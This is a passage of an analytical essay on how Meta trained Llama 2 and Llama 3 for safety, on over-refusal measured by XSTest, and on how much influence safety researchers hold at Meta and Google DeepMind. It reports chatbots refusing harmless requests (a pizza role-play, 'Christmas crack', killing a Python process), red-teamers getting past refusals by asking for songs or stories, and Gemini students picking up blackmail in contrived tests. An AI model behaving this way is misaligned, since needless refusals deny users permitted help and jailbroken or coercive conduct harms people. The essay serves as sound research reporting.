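On helpfulness comparisons, small margins raised the helpfulness model's accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%, and large margins raised it to 62.9%. Large margins helped most when one answer was clearly better but slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs.

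GenAI tested a different change on the safety model, adding a term to the loss that trained the model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Overall accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 73% to 90.4%. The second improvement matters more for the next stage of training, because the engineers used the safety score there to decide whether an answer was acceptable as well as to rank it.

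### When the safety score takes over

During reinforcement learning, the chat model needs a single reward for each answer. GenAI had tagged the prompts in its data that might provoke unsafe answers, and it combined the two scores with a simple rule:

- If the prompt has a safety tag, or the answer's safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

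The table shows the rule applied to three prompts. The scores for the drain answers are invented. Touvron and colleagues published the other scores but did not say whether those prompts had tags, so the table shows the car prompt with an assumed tag and the Ponzi prompt with and without one.

| Prompt and answer | Safety tag | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a drain: mix bleach and vinegar | No | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
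| Cleaning a drain: use baking soda, vinegar and hot water | No | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cheating customers by selling them cars that don't run: a refusal | Yes | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| How a Ponzi scheme works: a full explanation | No | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The same explanation | Yes | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 |

The drain question is harmless and has no tag, but the cutoff still catches the dangerous answer. With the car prompt, the tag makes a refusal the best reply even though it barely helps the user. In the Ponzi example, the tag alone determines whether the model learns to explain a well-known fraud or to avoid the subject. So whoever tagged the prompts had considerable influence over the model's behavior.

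GenAI needed the tags because the cutoff missed many unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test, 89% of answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of unsafe answers scored that low. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% of unsafe answers would have kept their helpfulness reward.

DeepMind had trained Sparrow by adding the preference and rule scores together, so both counted for every reply. Meta's rule ignores helpfulness when a prompt is tagged. It then scores two safe answers on safety alone, so a curt refusal can beat a careful, useful reply. GenAI reduced this risk by including helpfulness comparisons as 10% of the safety model's training data, which made the model more accurate when both answers were safe.

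### Training the chat model on the reward

GenAI produced five successive versions of the chat model by preference training. For the first four, it used only rejection sampling, in which the model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the engineers fine-tuned the chat model on those answers. This resembles the reranking in LaMDA and Sparrow, except that the best answer becomes training data. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers, and the engineers fine-tuned the smaller models on the best of them.

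Version 3 of the chat model became worse at writing rhymes because the engineers had trained it only on answers from version 2. They fixed the problem by adding the best answers from all the earlier versions. A model can lose safety training in the same way, and might forget, for example, how to respond to someone in danger.

After version 4, GenAI added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes one answer to each prompt in a batch, and the rewards are used to adjust it slightly before the next batch. Low rewards make bad answers less likely, whereas rejection sampling only discards them. GenAI included the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

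In the last technique, context distillation, engineers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt and saved the more careful answer that resulted. They then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. GenAI also wrote instructions for particular kinds of risk, with a template for the reply, and these improved safety scores more than a general instruction did.

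Context distillation could also make answers worse. One user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol was an elephant because Republicans were fat and lazy. Without the technique, the model answered no and described the Thomas Nast cartoon that had introduced the symbol. With it, the model's answer criticized stereotypes about weight and politics but didn't explain the elephant.

GenAI therefore used context distillation only on prompts written to provoke harm, and kept a new answer only if it got a higher safety score than the original. This check helped keep distillation from making good answers worse, but it did not measure usefulness, so a vague lecture could still pass.

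### More safety data, more refusals

GenAI trained six versions of the model on different amounts of safety data to see whether safety training made it less helpful. Each version used the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the amount of safety data grew, the average safety score rose and the most unsafe answers disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. GenAI scored the answers with its own reward models, so the result depends on how well those models detected unhelpful refusals.

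Adding safety data made some individual answers less helpful, which the average scores don't show. In one prompt, the user asks the model to play a woman who has strong opinions about pizza and considers pineapple on it an abomination, then invites her out for a slice after work. When trained on half the safety data, the model played along, and its answer got a helpfulness score of 0.81. When trained on all of it, the model replied that it was inappropriate to discuss strong opinions about pizza in a professional setting, and the score fell to 0.04.

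GenAI also trained a classifier to detect false refusals. As the engineers added safety data, false refusals on the ordinary helpfulness test rose from one to eight, or from 0.006% to 0.05% of prompts. On a separate set of 210 borderline prompts, which look dangerous but aren't, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. The model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it interpreted "crack" as cocaine. It also refused to help with a "bomb drink" for a party.

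How much false refusals matter depends on who uses the chatbot. Someone who mostly wants help with emails might never see one, while a nurse asking about overdoses could see them every day. One prompt in Meta's safety evaluation comes from a person who claims to run an emergency room and asks how suicidal patients might outsmart the staff. Refusing is sensible if the claim is false, but could put a patient at risk if it is true.

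### Red teaming and the delayed model

More than 350 people, including Meta employees, contract workers and staff from outside companies, tried to make Llama 2 produce harmful answers. The group included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights, law and responsible AI. Early versions sometimes labeled a request inappropriate and then carried it out. The testers also found that they could get around refusals by asking for a song or story, or by phrasing a harmful request in positive, empowering language.

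After each red-teaming exercise, GenAI analyzed the conversations and used some of them to fine-tune the chat model and train the reward models. The red teamers therefore contributed directly to the training, unlike Bard's reviewers at Google.

GenAI measured progress by how many prompts each red teamer found per hour that made the model violate its safety guidelines. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new model also resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. The hourly rate is better evidence because red teamers could try new attacks, whereas a model trained on old attacks should resist those attacks. But 0.45 an hour is still high for a model that anyone can download and attack for weeks. The exercises tested only answers in English, although the prompts could be in other languages.

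Meta released Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but delayed the 34-billion-parameter model because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team", according to a footnote in the Llama 2 paper. This is the paper's clearest evidence that safety testing affected a release. Delaying a middle-sized model was probably only a minor setback for Meta, and the footnote doesn't identify who made the decision or show that anyone in safety could have held back the 70-billion-parameter model.

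Meta also released the pretrained models, which had no safety training. It had not filtered toxic text out of their training data, and it told developers to use them only after significant safety tuning. Safety training therefore protected the public only when developers used GenAI's chat version or did similar training themselves.

### Meta's own standards

For the final safety evaluation, GenAI wrote about 2,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and had three people rate each answer. The Llama 2 chat models had a similar or lower share of violations than ChatGPT and several open models. They did worst on unqualified advice, partly because they sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional".

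Touvron and colleagues warn that the choice of prompts, the guidelines and the raters' opinions all affected these results, and that the content standards were probably biased toward their own model. For example, a competing model might lose points for giving sound advice about credit card debt without the disclaimer that Meta trained its own model to include. The violation rate also doesn't measure usefulness. Falcon, an open model, seldom broke the rules in single exchanges, largely because its answers were only a sentence or two long.

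GenAI had GPT-4, a more neutral judge than Meta's own reward models, compare Llama 2's answers with ChatGPT's. Llama 2's lead was smaller than it had been with the reward models, but its latest version still won more than 60% of the time. That makes it less likely that Llama 2 had only learned to score well on those models. The result doesn't show whether Llama 2 was too cautious, because GPT-4 may also have rated careful answers higher.

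### Borrowed methods and credited people

GenAI took several of its methods from safety researchers elsewhere. Context distillation came from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company founded with a focus on safety. GenAI also trained its reward models on Anthropic's public data, including 43,966 comparisons about harmlessness. One reason it gave for building two reward models was Anthropic's finding that helpfulness and safety can conflict. The basic ranking loss and the reinforcement learning procedure followed work at OpenAI. GenAI's own additions included the margins in the ranking loss, the rule for combining the two reward models' scores, and the safety check on context distillation.

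FAIR had some influence too. Touvron and colleagues cite the earlier study of chatbot safety by Jing Xu, Emily Dinan and others at FAIR, along with work from DeepMind, to justify leaving toxic text in the pretraining data. They argue that heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about minority groups, and that a model that has seen toxic text needs fewer examples to become safe. A product group could thus use safety researchers' findings, even from competing companies, without employing the researchers or giving them any say in the product.

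The Llama 2 paper's credits group the authors by seniority rather than by task, so they don't show who led safety, whereas the credits in Google's Gemini report do. The acknowledgments list 21 organizers of the red team. Only four of them (Dan Bikel, Cristian Canton Ferrer, Pushkar Mishra and Rashi Rungta) are also authors, all in the least senior group. The acknowledgments also list 15 people who organized the annotation and its quality control, none of whom is an author.

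Some of the authors had studied harms before, including Adina Williams and Melanie Kambadur, who had worked with Eric Smith on demographic bias. Kambadur was one of Llama 2's technical managers, so the project's leaders included someone with expertise in responsible AI. It is still unclear who wrote the safety guidelines, chose the 0.15 cutoff or decided which prompts got a tag, though those decisions determined how cautious the model became.

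### Over-refusal in independent tests

Researchers outside Meta soon measured how often the chat model refused harmless requests. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds or a Python process (a running program), and 200 harmful questions for contrast. They classified every answer by hand, counting it as a partial refusal if the model objected but still answered at least part of the question.

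They tested the largest Llama 2 chat model with and without Meta's original system prompt, which is text that the software places before every conversation. The prompt instructed the model to be as helpful as possible "while being safe" and listed several kinds of harmful content to avoid.

| Model | Harmless questions, full refusal | Harmless questions, partial refusal | Harmful questions, full compliance |
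|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |

With its system prompt, Llama 2 treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for drugs. It fully or partly refused all 25 test questions that used violent words in a harmless context, including one about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. GPT-4 refused far less often but complied with only one of the harmful questions, so Llama 2 could have been much less restrictive and still safe on this test.

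The system prompt caused about half of Llama 2's refusals of safe questions. Removing it cut full and partial refusals combined from 59.6% to 29.6%, and the model still did not fully comply with any harmful question. Meta dropped the prompt after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticized it. The remaining refusals came from the trained model. Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "kill" appeared mostly in dangerous requests in the safety data, so the model learned to react to those words rather than to the meaning of the whole question. They could not check this because Meta had not published the data.

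XSTest doesn't show how often ordinary people got a false refusal, since its questions were written to cause them. Meta had already found the same weakness on a smaller scale in its own test of borderline questions. It found almost no false refusals in its test of ordinary questions, and both results can be right for different users.

### What Meta changed in Llama 3

Meta explicitly aimed to balance harmful answers against false refusals in Llama 3's safety training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the engineers measured a violation rate and a false refusal rate and adjusted the training data to lower both. They also added borderline prompts with helpful answers to the fine-tuning data, whereas GenAI had used such prompts to measure false refusals during Llama 2's development. This addressed the cause that Röttger and colleagues had suspected, because a model trained on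 harmless questions containing "kill" can't rely on that word alone to decide whether to refuse.

Meta also changed the preference training. It used one reward model "covering different capabilities" instead of two, and dropped the margins because they helped less as the data grew. It replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a similar ranking loss but doesn't need a reward model's scores. DPO measures how much more likely the chat model has become to write each answer since this stage of training began, and raises that number for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Meta found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and produced models that followed instructions better. Meta still used the reward model to pick the best draft, usually out of 10 to 30, for supervised fine-tuning.

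For Llama 3, Meta's engineers controlled caution by choosing the proportions of harmful, borderline and ordinary examples in the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes no rule that lets a safety score take over below a cutoff. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher share of safety data than the 70-billion one to reach similar safety, and was worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from borderline ones. Safety training in English carried over poorly to other languages, so Meta collected separate data for each.

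Meta also gave annotators a guideline on the tone of refusals. It found that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity. Meta based its safety tests partly on a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. Bertie Vidgen, who co-wrote XSTest, was the lead author of the paper that introduced the list. Llama 3's developers also knew of XSTest, but they relied on their own tests, with more than 4,000 prompts per language or capability, because public tests did not cover many of the model's new abilities.

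In those tests, Llama 3 struck a reasonable balance between following the rules and answering harmless requests. The largest version broke the rules much less often than a competing open model but refused more harmless requests. In tests with long documents, it beat one competitor on both measures. It was much safer than another but refused harmless requests more often. Meta kept the competitors anonymous because outsiders could not reproduce the results. As with Llama 2, Meta wrote the rules, the questions and the guidelines for grading the answers.

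Outside researchers have since shown that further safety training can easily make a model refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on sets of safety examples. When the training answers were bare refusals, the model's compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 48% with 256 examples to 16% with 2,048. When the answers explained the danger without refusing, compliance stayed between 71% and 75% with up to 1,024 examples. Both methods kept compliance with harmful prompts at 6% or less. Combining a refusal with an explanation, as Llama 2's answers usually did, lowered compliance with the harmless prompts to between 36% and 39%.

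The size of the effect also varies by model. For *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), researchers gave several finished chat models extra DPO training on safety, then tested them with OR-Bench, one of several newer tests of false refusals listed in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025). Most of the models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable, but the rate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose sharply with more than 2,000 training examples and passed 20% at nearly 4,000. It was also the safest model tested.

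## Do safety researchers gain or lose influence inside model-building teams?

In 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the remaining members to GenAI, and in 2024 Google moved its responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind. Such moves could increase safety researchers' influence by placing them beside the people who can change the model, or reduce it by making them answer to managers who have to ship it. Interview studies and accounts by Google DeepMind's own safety teams suggest that researchers inside model-building teams can do a good deal to change how a model behaves but have little power to stop its release.

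### Access and authority

The case for putting safety researchers inside a model-building team goes like this:

1. A chat model's safety depends on detailed training decisions, such as which example answers engineers use and how much weight the reward gives to safety.
2. To find out which decisions matter, a researcher needs the training data, unfinished versions of the model and enough computing power to retrain it.
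3. Companies share these with the people who build the model and with few others.
4. A researcher on the inside can therefore fix problems that an outsider can only point out.

Experience with Llama 2 supports this. Röttger and colleagues couldn't test their explanation for its false refusals without seeing Meta's safety data, but anyone at GenAI with access to that data could have tested the explanation.

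Outsiders may also misunderstand why a model fails. Rohin Shah leads the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that researchers used to publish jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, as proof that companies were bad at aligning their models. According to Shah, Google DeepMind now tries to stop jailbreaks but had not tried at the time, because it didn't think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry.

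Outside researchers still have some influence. GenAI took context distillation from Anthropic, and Shah said the most useful outside research for Google DeepMind was probably work by Redwood Research, a nonprofit, on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. But these ideas change a model only if someone inside the company adopts them. Shah advised outside researchers to talk to someone at the company before they start, and to bring something easy to use, such as a dataset that improves one measure without making others worse.

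The case against also has four steps:

1. Executives judge the managers of a model-building team largely by whether it launches good models on time.
2. Those managers decide what their safety researchers work on and which of their changes go into the model.
3. Some safety work delays a launch or makes the model worse at something else.
4. Managers will usually favor the launch when the two conflict, so safety researchers can adjust a model but can't stop it.

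Researchers who expect to lose these arguments may also stop having them, and then nobody outside the team learns about the conflict.

Keeping safety staff separate doesn't solve this by itself. Google's release reviewers worked outside the team that built Bard and had neither access to its training nor authority over its launch. A company could give safety researchers both by seating them with the engineers but having them report to someone who isn't responsible for shipping the model. The two arguments are therefore compatible, since one is mainly about access and the other about authority.

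### What people who do this work told interviewers

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most were current or former members of responsible AI projects at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without that focus. The companies, which the researchers did not name, had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees.

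Colleagues on product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics workers and said they wanted to help, but difficulties began when the ethics workers wanted something changed. The companies organized their work around launches, so teams could easily skip a fix that might delay one. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and prevented harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations cut ethics workers off from the people who knew how things worked. The ethics workers had little authority, so they relied on persuasion. Those who spoke up took a personal risk, which was especially serious for people from marginalized backgrounds.

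Joining the training team would solve only some of these problems. A safety researcher who works with the same engineers every day doesn't have to find out whom to ask about the reward model. But the launch date is just as close, and the researcher now has to meet it too. The finding about reorganizations also means that the moves at Google and Meta had a downside, at least for a while, even if they put safety staff in a better position.

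Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined, some because they had signed nondisclosure agreements, and those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually willing to take risks. One of the study's four authors worked at Google Research. Some interviewees belonged to dedicated responsible AI teams and others to Trust and Safety or similar groups, so the study is mostly about people trying to influence product teams from outside.

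In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80% of people who audit algorithms reported making recommendations that were never carried out. Even a very successful auditor will have had some advice ignored, so the figure doesn't show that auditors lack influence. It does suggest that distance from the product team doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow an auditor's advice.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), an interview study of what helps companies adopt responsible AI practices, comes closer to the situation of embedded staff. It included only people who worked closely with product, policy or legal teams and whose work directly affected machine learning products. Their accounts can describe what working near a product is like, but can't show whether they would have achieved more elsewhere.

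The wider literature has the same problem. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in industry, published up to August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies included a controlled experiment. About 80% of the studies had participants from the United States, and only nine had participants from Asia.

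Deng and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and that the work had become more professional and routine, but that the people doing it still often lacked training, expertise and organizational support. The studies cover fairness, privacy and accessibility, among other topics, at many kinds of companies, so they are only indirect evidence about the few hundred people who might tune a chat model. They give good reason to believe that launches and weak support hinder safety work, but they can't show whether moving safety researchers elsewhere in the organization would help.

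### Google DeepMind's safety teams in 2024

Google DeepMind provides more direct evidence, because its safety researchers have described their work several times. These descriptions are self-reported, and some are recruitment posts, whose writers had a reason to make the job sound influential.

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes the lab's AI Safety and Alignment organization, led at the time by Anca Dragan. Its Gemini Safety team did the safety training for then-current Gemini models. Its AGI Safety and Alignment team worked on the risk that future systems could threaten human survival. A third group, Voices of All in Alignment, studied how to align models with people who hold different values and viewpoints.

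Safety staff, under a head of safety, were training Gemini while Google's chatbot team was still in a product division. This makes it hard to argue that Google's reorganizations removed safety researchers from post-training altogether.

The AGI team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in size. It had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is counted, excluding those working on the safety of present models. The growth is impressive for a safety team, but the group was small by Google's standards.

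In 2024, the AGI team's research focused less on making Gemini a better chatbot than on helping people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, testing for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The team tested Gemini models for dangerous capabilities, but a different team trained Gemini to answer safely.

### A team that chose other work

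Shah and Farquhar (2026) give the AGI team's explanation for this division in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. They write that the team had historically worked on more conceptual approaches and "avoided working on things that were current-day priorities for Gemini", because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to the risks of future systems.

This weakens the claim that product pressure simply pushed alignment researchers out of chat training. At least some of them had stayed away because they thought other problems mattered more. Others took part, including Amelia Glaese, who had co-led Sparrow and was in charge of human data for the first Gemini. An alignment researcher's absence from a list of Gemini's trainers is therefore poor evidence that they were excluded.

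This explanation comes from the team's leaders, who might prefer to remember a lack of influence as a choice. It is more believable because Farquhar and Shah (2026) also admit, in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, that their focus on future systems probably made them late to useful work on present ones. Their account covers only one team, so it doesn't explain what happened to Google's responsible AI researchers or release reviewers, many of whom had always worked on present-day harms.

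The team also had considerable freedom. In a February 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind said researchers could choose their own projects if they convinced Shah that the work would help and found enough collaborators. None of the projects lacked computing power, whereas FAIR's Llama researchers had quarreled over processors. The team estimated that adding a given percentage of people would help about ten times as much as adding the same percentage of computing power. But Google DeepMind also conceded in the post that more urgent matters pushed AGI safety aside at least some of the time.

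Since then the team has moved closer to Gemini. An early step was a new applied interpretability subteam, which would use knowledge of what happens inside a model to make models safer in production, according to Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring*. By July 2026 another group, Deep Alignment, was working with Gemini teams to get its projects into production.

Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change. Current models now seem similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research that alignment methods may carry over. Habits that developers build into today's models may also persist in later ones. And if a near-future Gemini is going to do AI research, somebody has to align it soon. Only the last reason depends on very fast AI progress, but all three assume that current models are now relevant to the team's original concern. By this account, the researchers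 returned to chat training because their view of the risks had changed, not because of a reorganization.

### What they found in Gemini's post-training

In mid-2026 the AGI team published three studies that no outsider could have done on Gemini. The studies are also relevant to how much preference training matters for safety.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Researchers made the latter by fine-tuning the pretrained models on Gemini's own mixture of examples. The production versions had gone through further stages, such as reinforcement learning.

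The tests covered unsafe answers, false refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating on an optimization task. The researchers also ran both kinds of model on 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and had another model look for problems in the answers. The two kinds behaved very similarly, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that SFT was a good stage for safety interventions in Gemini, but warned that this might not be true of other companies' models or later Geminis.

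If the result holds, preference training added little to the safety these two models had already gained from pretraining and SFT. That is a big change from Sparrow and Llama 2, whose developers relied on reward models for much of the safety training.

Readers of Google DeepMind's post raised some good objections. One suggested that Google might be bad at reinforcement learning for safety. That wouldn't make the measurements wrong, but a company that did it better might get more out of it. Another reader asked how much of the effect came from SFT and how much from pretraining, which a comparison between SFT-only and finished models can't show. A third asked whether the SFT data and settings were exactly the same as those used for the production models. If they weren't, the difference could have hidden some real effect of the later stages.

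Engineers often train one model, the student, on example answers written by another, the teacher. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* gives another reason for caution. It examined how unwanted habits pass from teacher to student, and why removing the obvious bad examples so often fails to stop them. The habits included doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

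The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model, but changed which models had written the answers. Gemini 3 Flash picked up both habits when it learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it learned from the original answers in Olmo's data, which two other companies' models had written.

They then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, these were 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, 540 where an answer involved role play. Both habits followed the same pattern:

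| Answers to the small set of prompts | Answers to all the other prompts | Did the student have the habit? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Other models' | Other models' | No |
| Gemini's | Other models' | Yes |
| Other models' | Gemini's | No |
| None, because the prompts were removed | Gemini's | Yes, almost as much as before |

The last row is surprising. Removing the prompts hardly helped, apparently because the student could learn the habit from Gemini's other answers, but replacing the answers did help. Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. The blackmail rate rose when the researchers used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each refused by at least one of the models.

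A safety researcher who is only allowed to ask engineers to delete bad examples would therefore achieve little. Replacing those examples requires more access, because someone has to choose a better teacher, generate new answers and retrain the model to see whether the change worked.

These results also leave an indirect role for preference training. Suppose one version of Gemini learns to be tactful through reinforcement learning and then writes examples for the next version. SFT on those examples would pass on the tact, and anyone testing the second model would attribute it entirely to SFT. The researchers point out that a behavior is easier to transfer once a teacher model has learned it, for instance through reinforcement learning.

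In the third study, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers wrote a short list of good traits and tried two ways of training Gemini 3 Flash to have them. In one, they trained Flash on invented blog posts, emails and research papers about a Gemini that already had the traits. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered difficult requests for advice with the relevant trait in its instructions, and the researchers trained Flash on the answers without the instructions. GenAI had used much the same technique, context distillation, for Llama 2.

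The researchers tested the model in situations unlike its training. In one test, it played a therapist while another model, posing as a client with delusions, tried to get it to agree with them. In the others, it was pressured to break a rule while working, faced a threat to its autonomy, or talked for five turns with a model that was trying to make it violate a trait. Training on the example answers improved behavior on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. The invented documents helped on most of them. General ability stayed about the same.

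They also tried replacing SFT with preference training. They paired each prompt with a preferred answer, written with the trait in mind, and a rejected one, written without it. Ordinary DPO, the method Meta had chosen for Llama 3, mostly taught the model to avoid the rejected answers rather than to give the preferred ones. A modified version sometimes did slightly better than SFT but was harder to keep stable, so the researchers decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

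The experiment shows why engineers who already know which behavior they want might prefer to demonstrate it rather than have raters compare answers. Comparisons are more useful when people can recognize a good answer but can't easily write one. No human rater compared answers in this experiment, so it is not a test of human feedback.

The project also produced some failures. To teach Flash to ask for clarification when a request was vague, the researchers wrote examples that each looked sensible, but the model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Some versions became worse at using software tools, and their failure to act could look like a principled refusal to do something harmful. A safety researcher who never checked the model's other abilities might have reported that as a success.

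### Advice, deadlines and about 100 constraints

This access doesn't let Shah's team block a model. When 80,000 Hours asked whether the team had a veto over training or deployment, Shah said that its role was advisory and that if Sundar Pichai disagreed with a recommendation, Pichai's decision would count. A July 2026 Google DeepMind job advertisement, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, also describes the team as advising executives.

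Shah objected to the question's premise because he doesn't think safety researchers should see themselves as the company's adversaries. He considers it his job to give decision makers the right information. This approach is sensible when decision makers want to hear it, but it offers less protection when they don't, or when the information never reaches them, as may have happened with the reviewers' advice on Bard.

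Safety changes from Shah's team also compete with Gemini's other requirements. He estimated that the model has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements at once, including speed, following instructions and speaking many languages, and said that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly harm any of the others. A dataset that makes the model safer may have to be dropped if it makes the model worse at something unrelated. Shah thinks the company cares about safety but can manage only a few safety changes at a time, so outsiders would do best to treat it as apathetic. In his summary of the December 2025 recording, the interview's host, Wiblin, adds that the team now needs people who will get obvious improvements into the product more than it needs people who want to write papers about ideal ones.

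This is a milder version of the case against embedding safety researchers in model-building teams. Even if nobody overrules them, a hundred other requirements could keep most of their proposals out. Those requirements may also explain why the team's clearest successes in production are outside the model's training. Shah and Farquhar report that the team helped build probes, which detect misuse from a model's internal activity, and monitors for AI agents working inside Google. Filters and monitors are easier to update because engineers can change them without retraining Gemini. The SFT study, by contrast, describes changes to Gemini's training data as something the team plans to try.

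Launch dates limit the testing too. Shah said that tying safety tests to a launch creates a strong incentive to do them fast, and that his team can ask for more time but not an unlimited amount. But Google DeepMind checks before every launch whether a model will, for example, help write suicide notes or incite violence, and Shah said the company won't launch a model if the results are bad enough. A fixed threshold can therefore stop a release, which an adviser can't do, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

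Shah wants more outside checks by independent evaluators with reasonable access to the company, partly because they don't share the biases of people who work there. He isn't neutral about his employer either, so it is significant that he doesn't consider an internal safety team sufficient.

Gemini Safety has a more direct part in training. In June 2026 it was looking for a senior researcher to work on post-training, according to Google DeepMind's job listing *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*. The new hire would design and ship methods for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, own "the path from research to production", and work closely with the AGI team and the Gemini post-training organization. But the safety specialists and the main post-training group were still different teams, so a safety method would need the cooperation of both.

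Meta's safety staff may have found it harder to gain influence than DeepMind's did. DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, with its own leaders and research plans, and that team could decide when to work on Gemini. Most of Meta's Responsible AI researchers joined GenAI because Meta had just broken up their team.

Dragan may have more influence over both safety and training than anyone else at Google. By December 2025 the former head of safety had become co-lead of Gemini's post-training, and she still managed Shah. If Shah thought a model was unsafe, he would tell her, and if she agreed, she would recommend to her own superiors that Google not launch it. Few safety researchers have had a manager with so much control over how a chatbot learns to behave. But Dragan is also responsible for finishing that chatbot, and Shah's warning goes further only if she agrees with it.

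## Did product pressure change what the chatbots were trained to do?

In one well-documented case, product pressure changed what Meta allowed its chatbots to do. The company loosened their limits after Mark Zuckerberg reportedly complained that they were too cautious, and safety staff objected to some of the results. Two well-known failures are weaker evidence. Google's image generator failed in February 2024 because its makers overcorrected for an old problem and missed an obvious new one. In April 2025, Meta used a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to climb a public ranking but released a different version.

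Training is only one influence on a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot stops recommending bleach and vinegar for blocked drains, engineers may have retrained it, changed its system prompt, or added a filter that blocks answers mentioning the mixture. All three methods enforce a company policy on what the chatbot may say. Engineers can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, while retraining takes much longer and can change unrelated behavior. News reports often don't distinguish between the three methods.

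### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation of people to the Gemini app in early February 2024 and turned it off about three weeks later. Many people were outraged by the app's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by its apparent refusal to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024).

Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini's image feature, which used a model called Imagen 2, to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people for general requests, such as a picture of someone walking a dog, but failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time the model also became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some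 harmless requests.

The first error came from applying a sensible rule too widely. Requests for football players and for German soldiers in 1943 both leave out race, so tuning that responds only to the missing detail will treat them alike. The second error was a false refusal, like Llama 2's refusal to answer questions about killing weeds.

Raghavan attributed the fault to "tuning," which could mean that engineers fine-tuned Imagen 2 on more varied pictures or that they instructed the chat model to add variety to a user's description before passing it to Imagen 2. The refusals could have come from training or from a filter. Raghavan's post doesn't mention raters or comparisons, so the episode is not evidence that preference training went wrong.

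It is clearer that Google wanted a product that worked for users around the world and avoided the scandals of earlier image generators. Fairness researchers want much the same thing, so it is hard to describe the result as putting product ahead of safety.

Raghavan did not say who chose the tuning or whether responsible AI researchers had tested it. The anonymous former employee who spoke to Fox Business said that the generative AI team had no obligation to work with the fairness team, because the two had different leaders. The source also said that employees had to launch products to get promoted, and that Google had stopped caring about fairness after ChatGPT. That last claim is hard to reconcile with a product tuned too heavily for diversity. Engineers who knew little about fairness research may have tried to apply it themselves, but the source did not say so, and Google called the source's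 account inaccurate.

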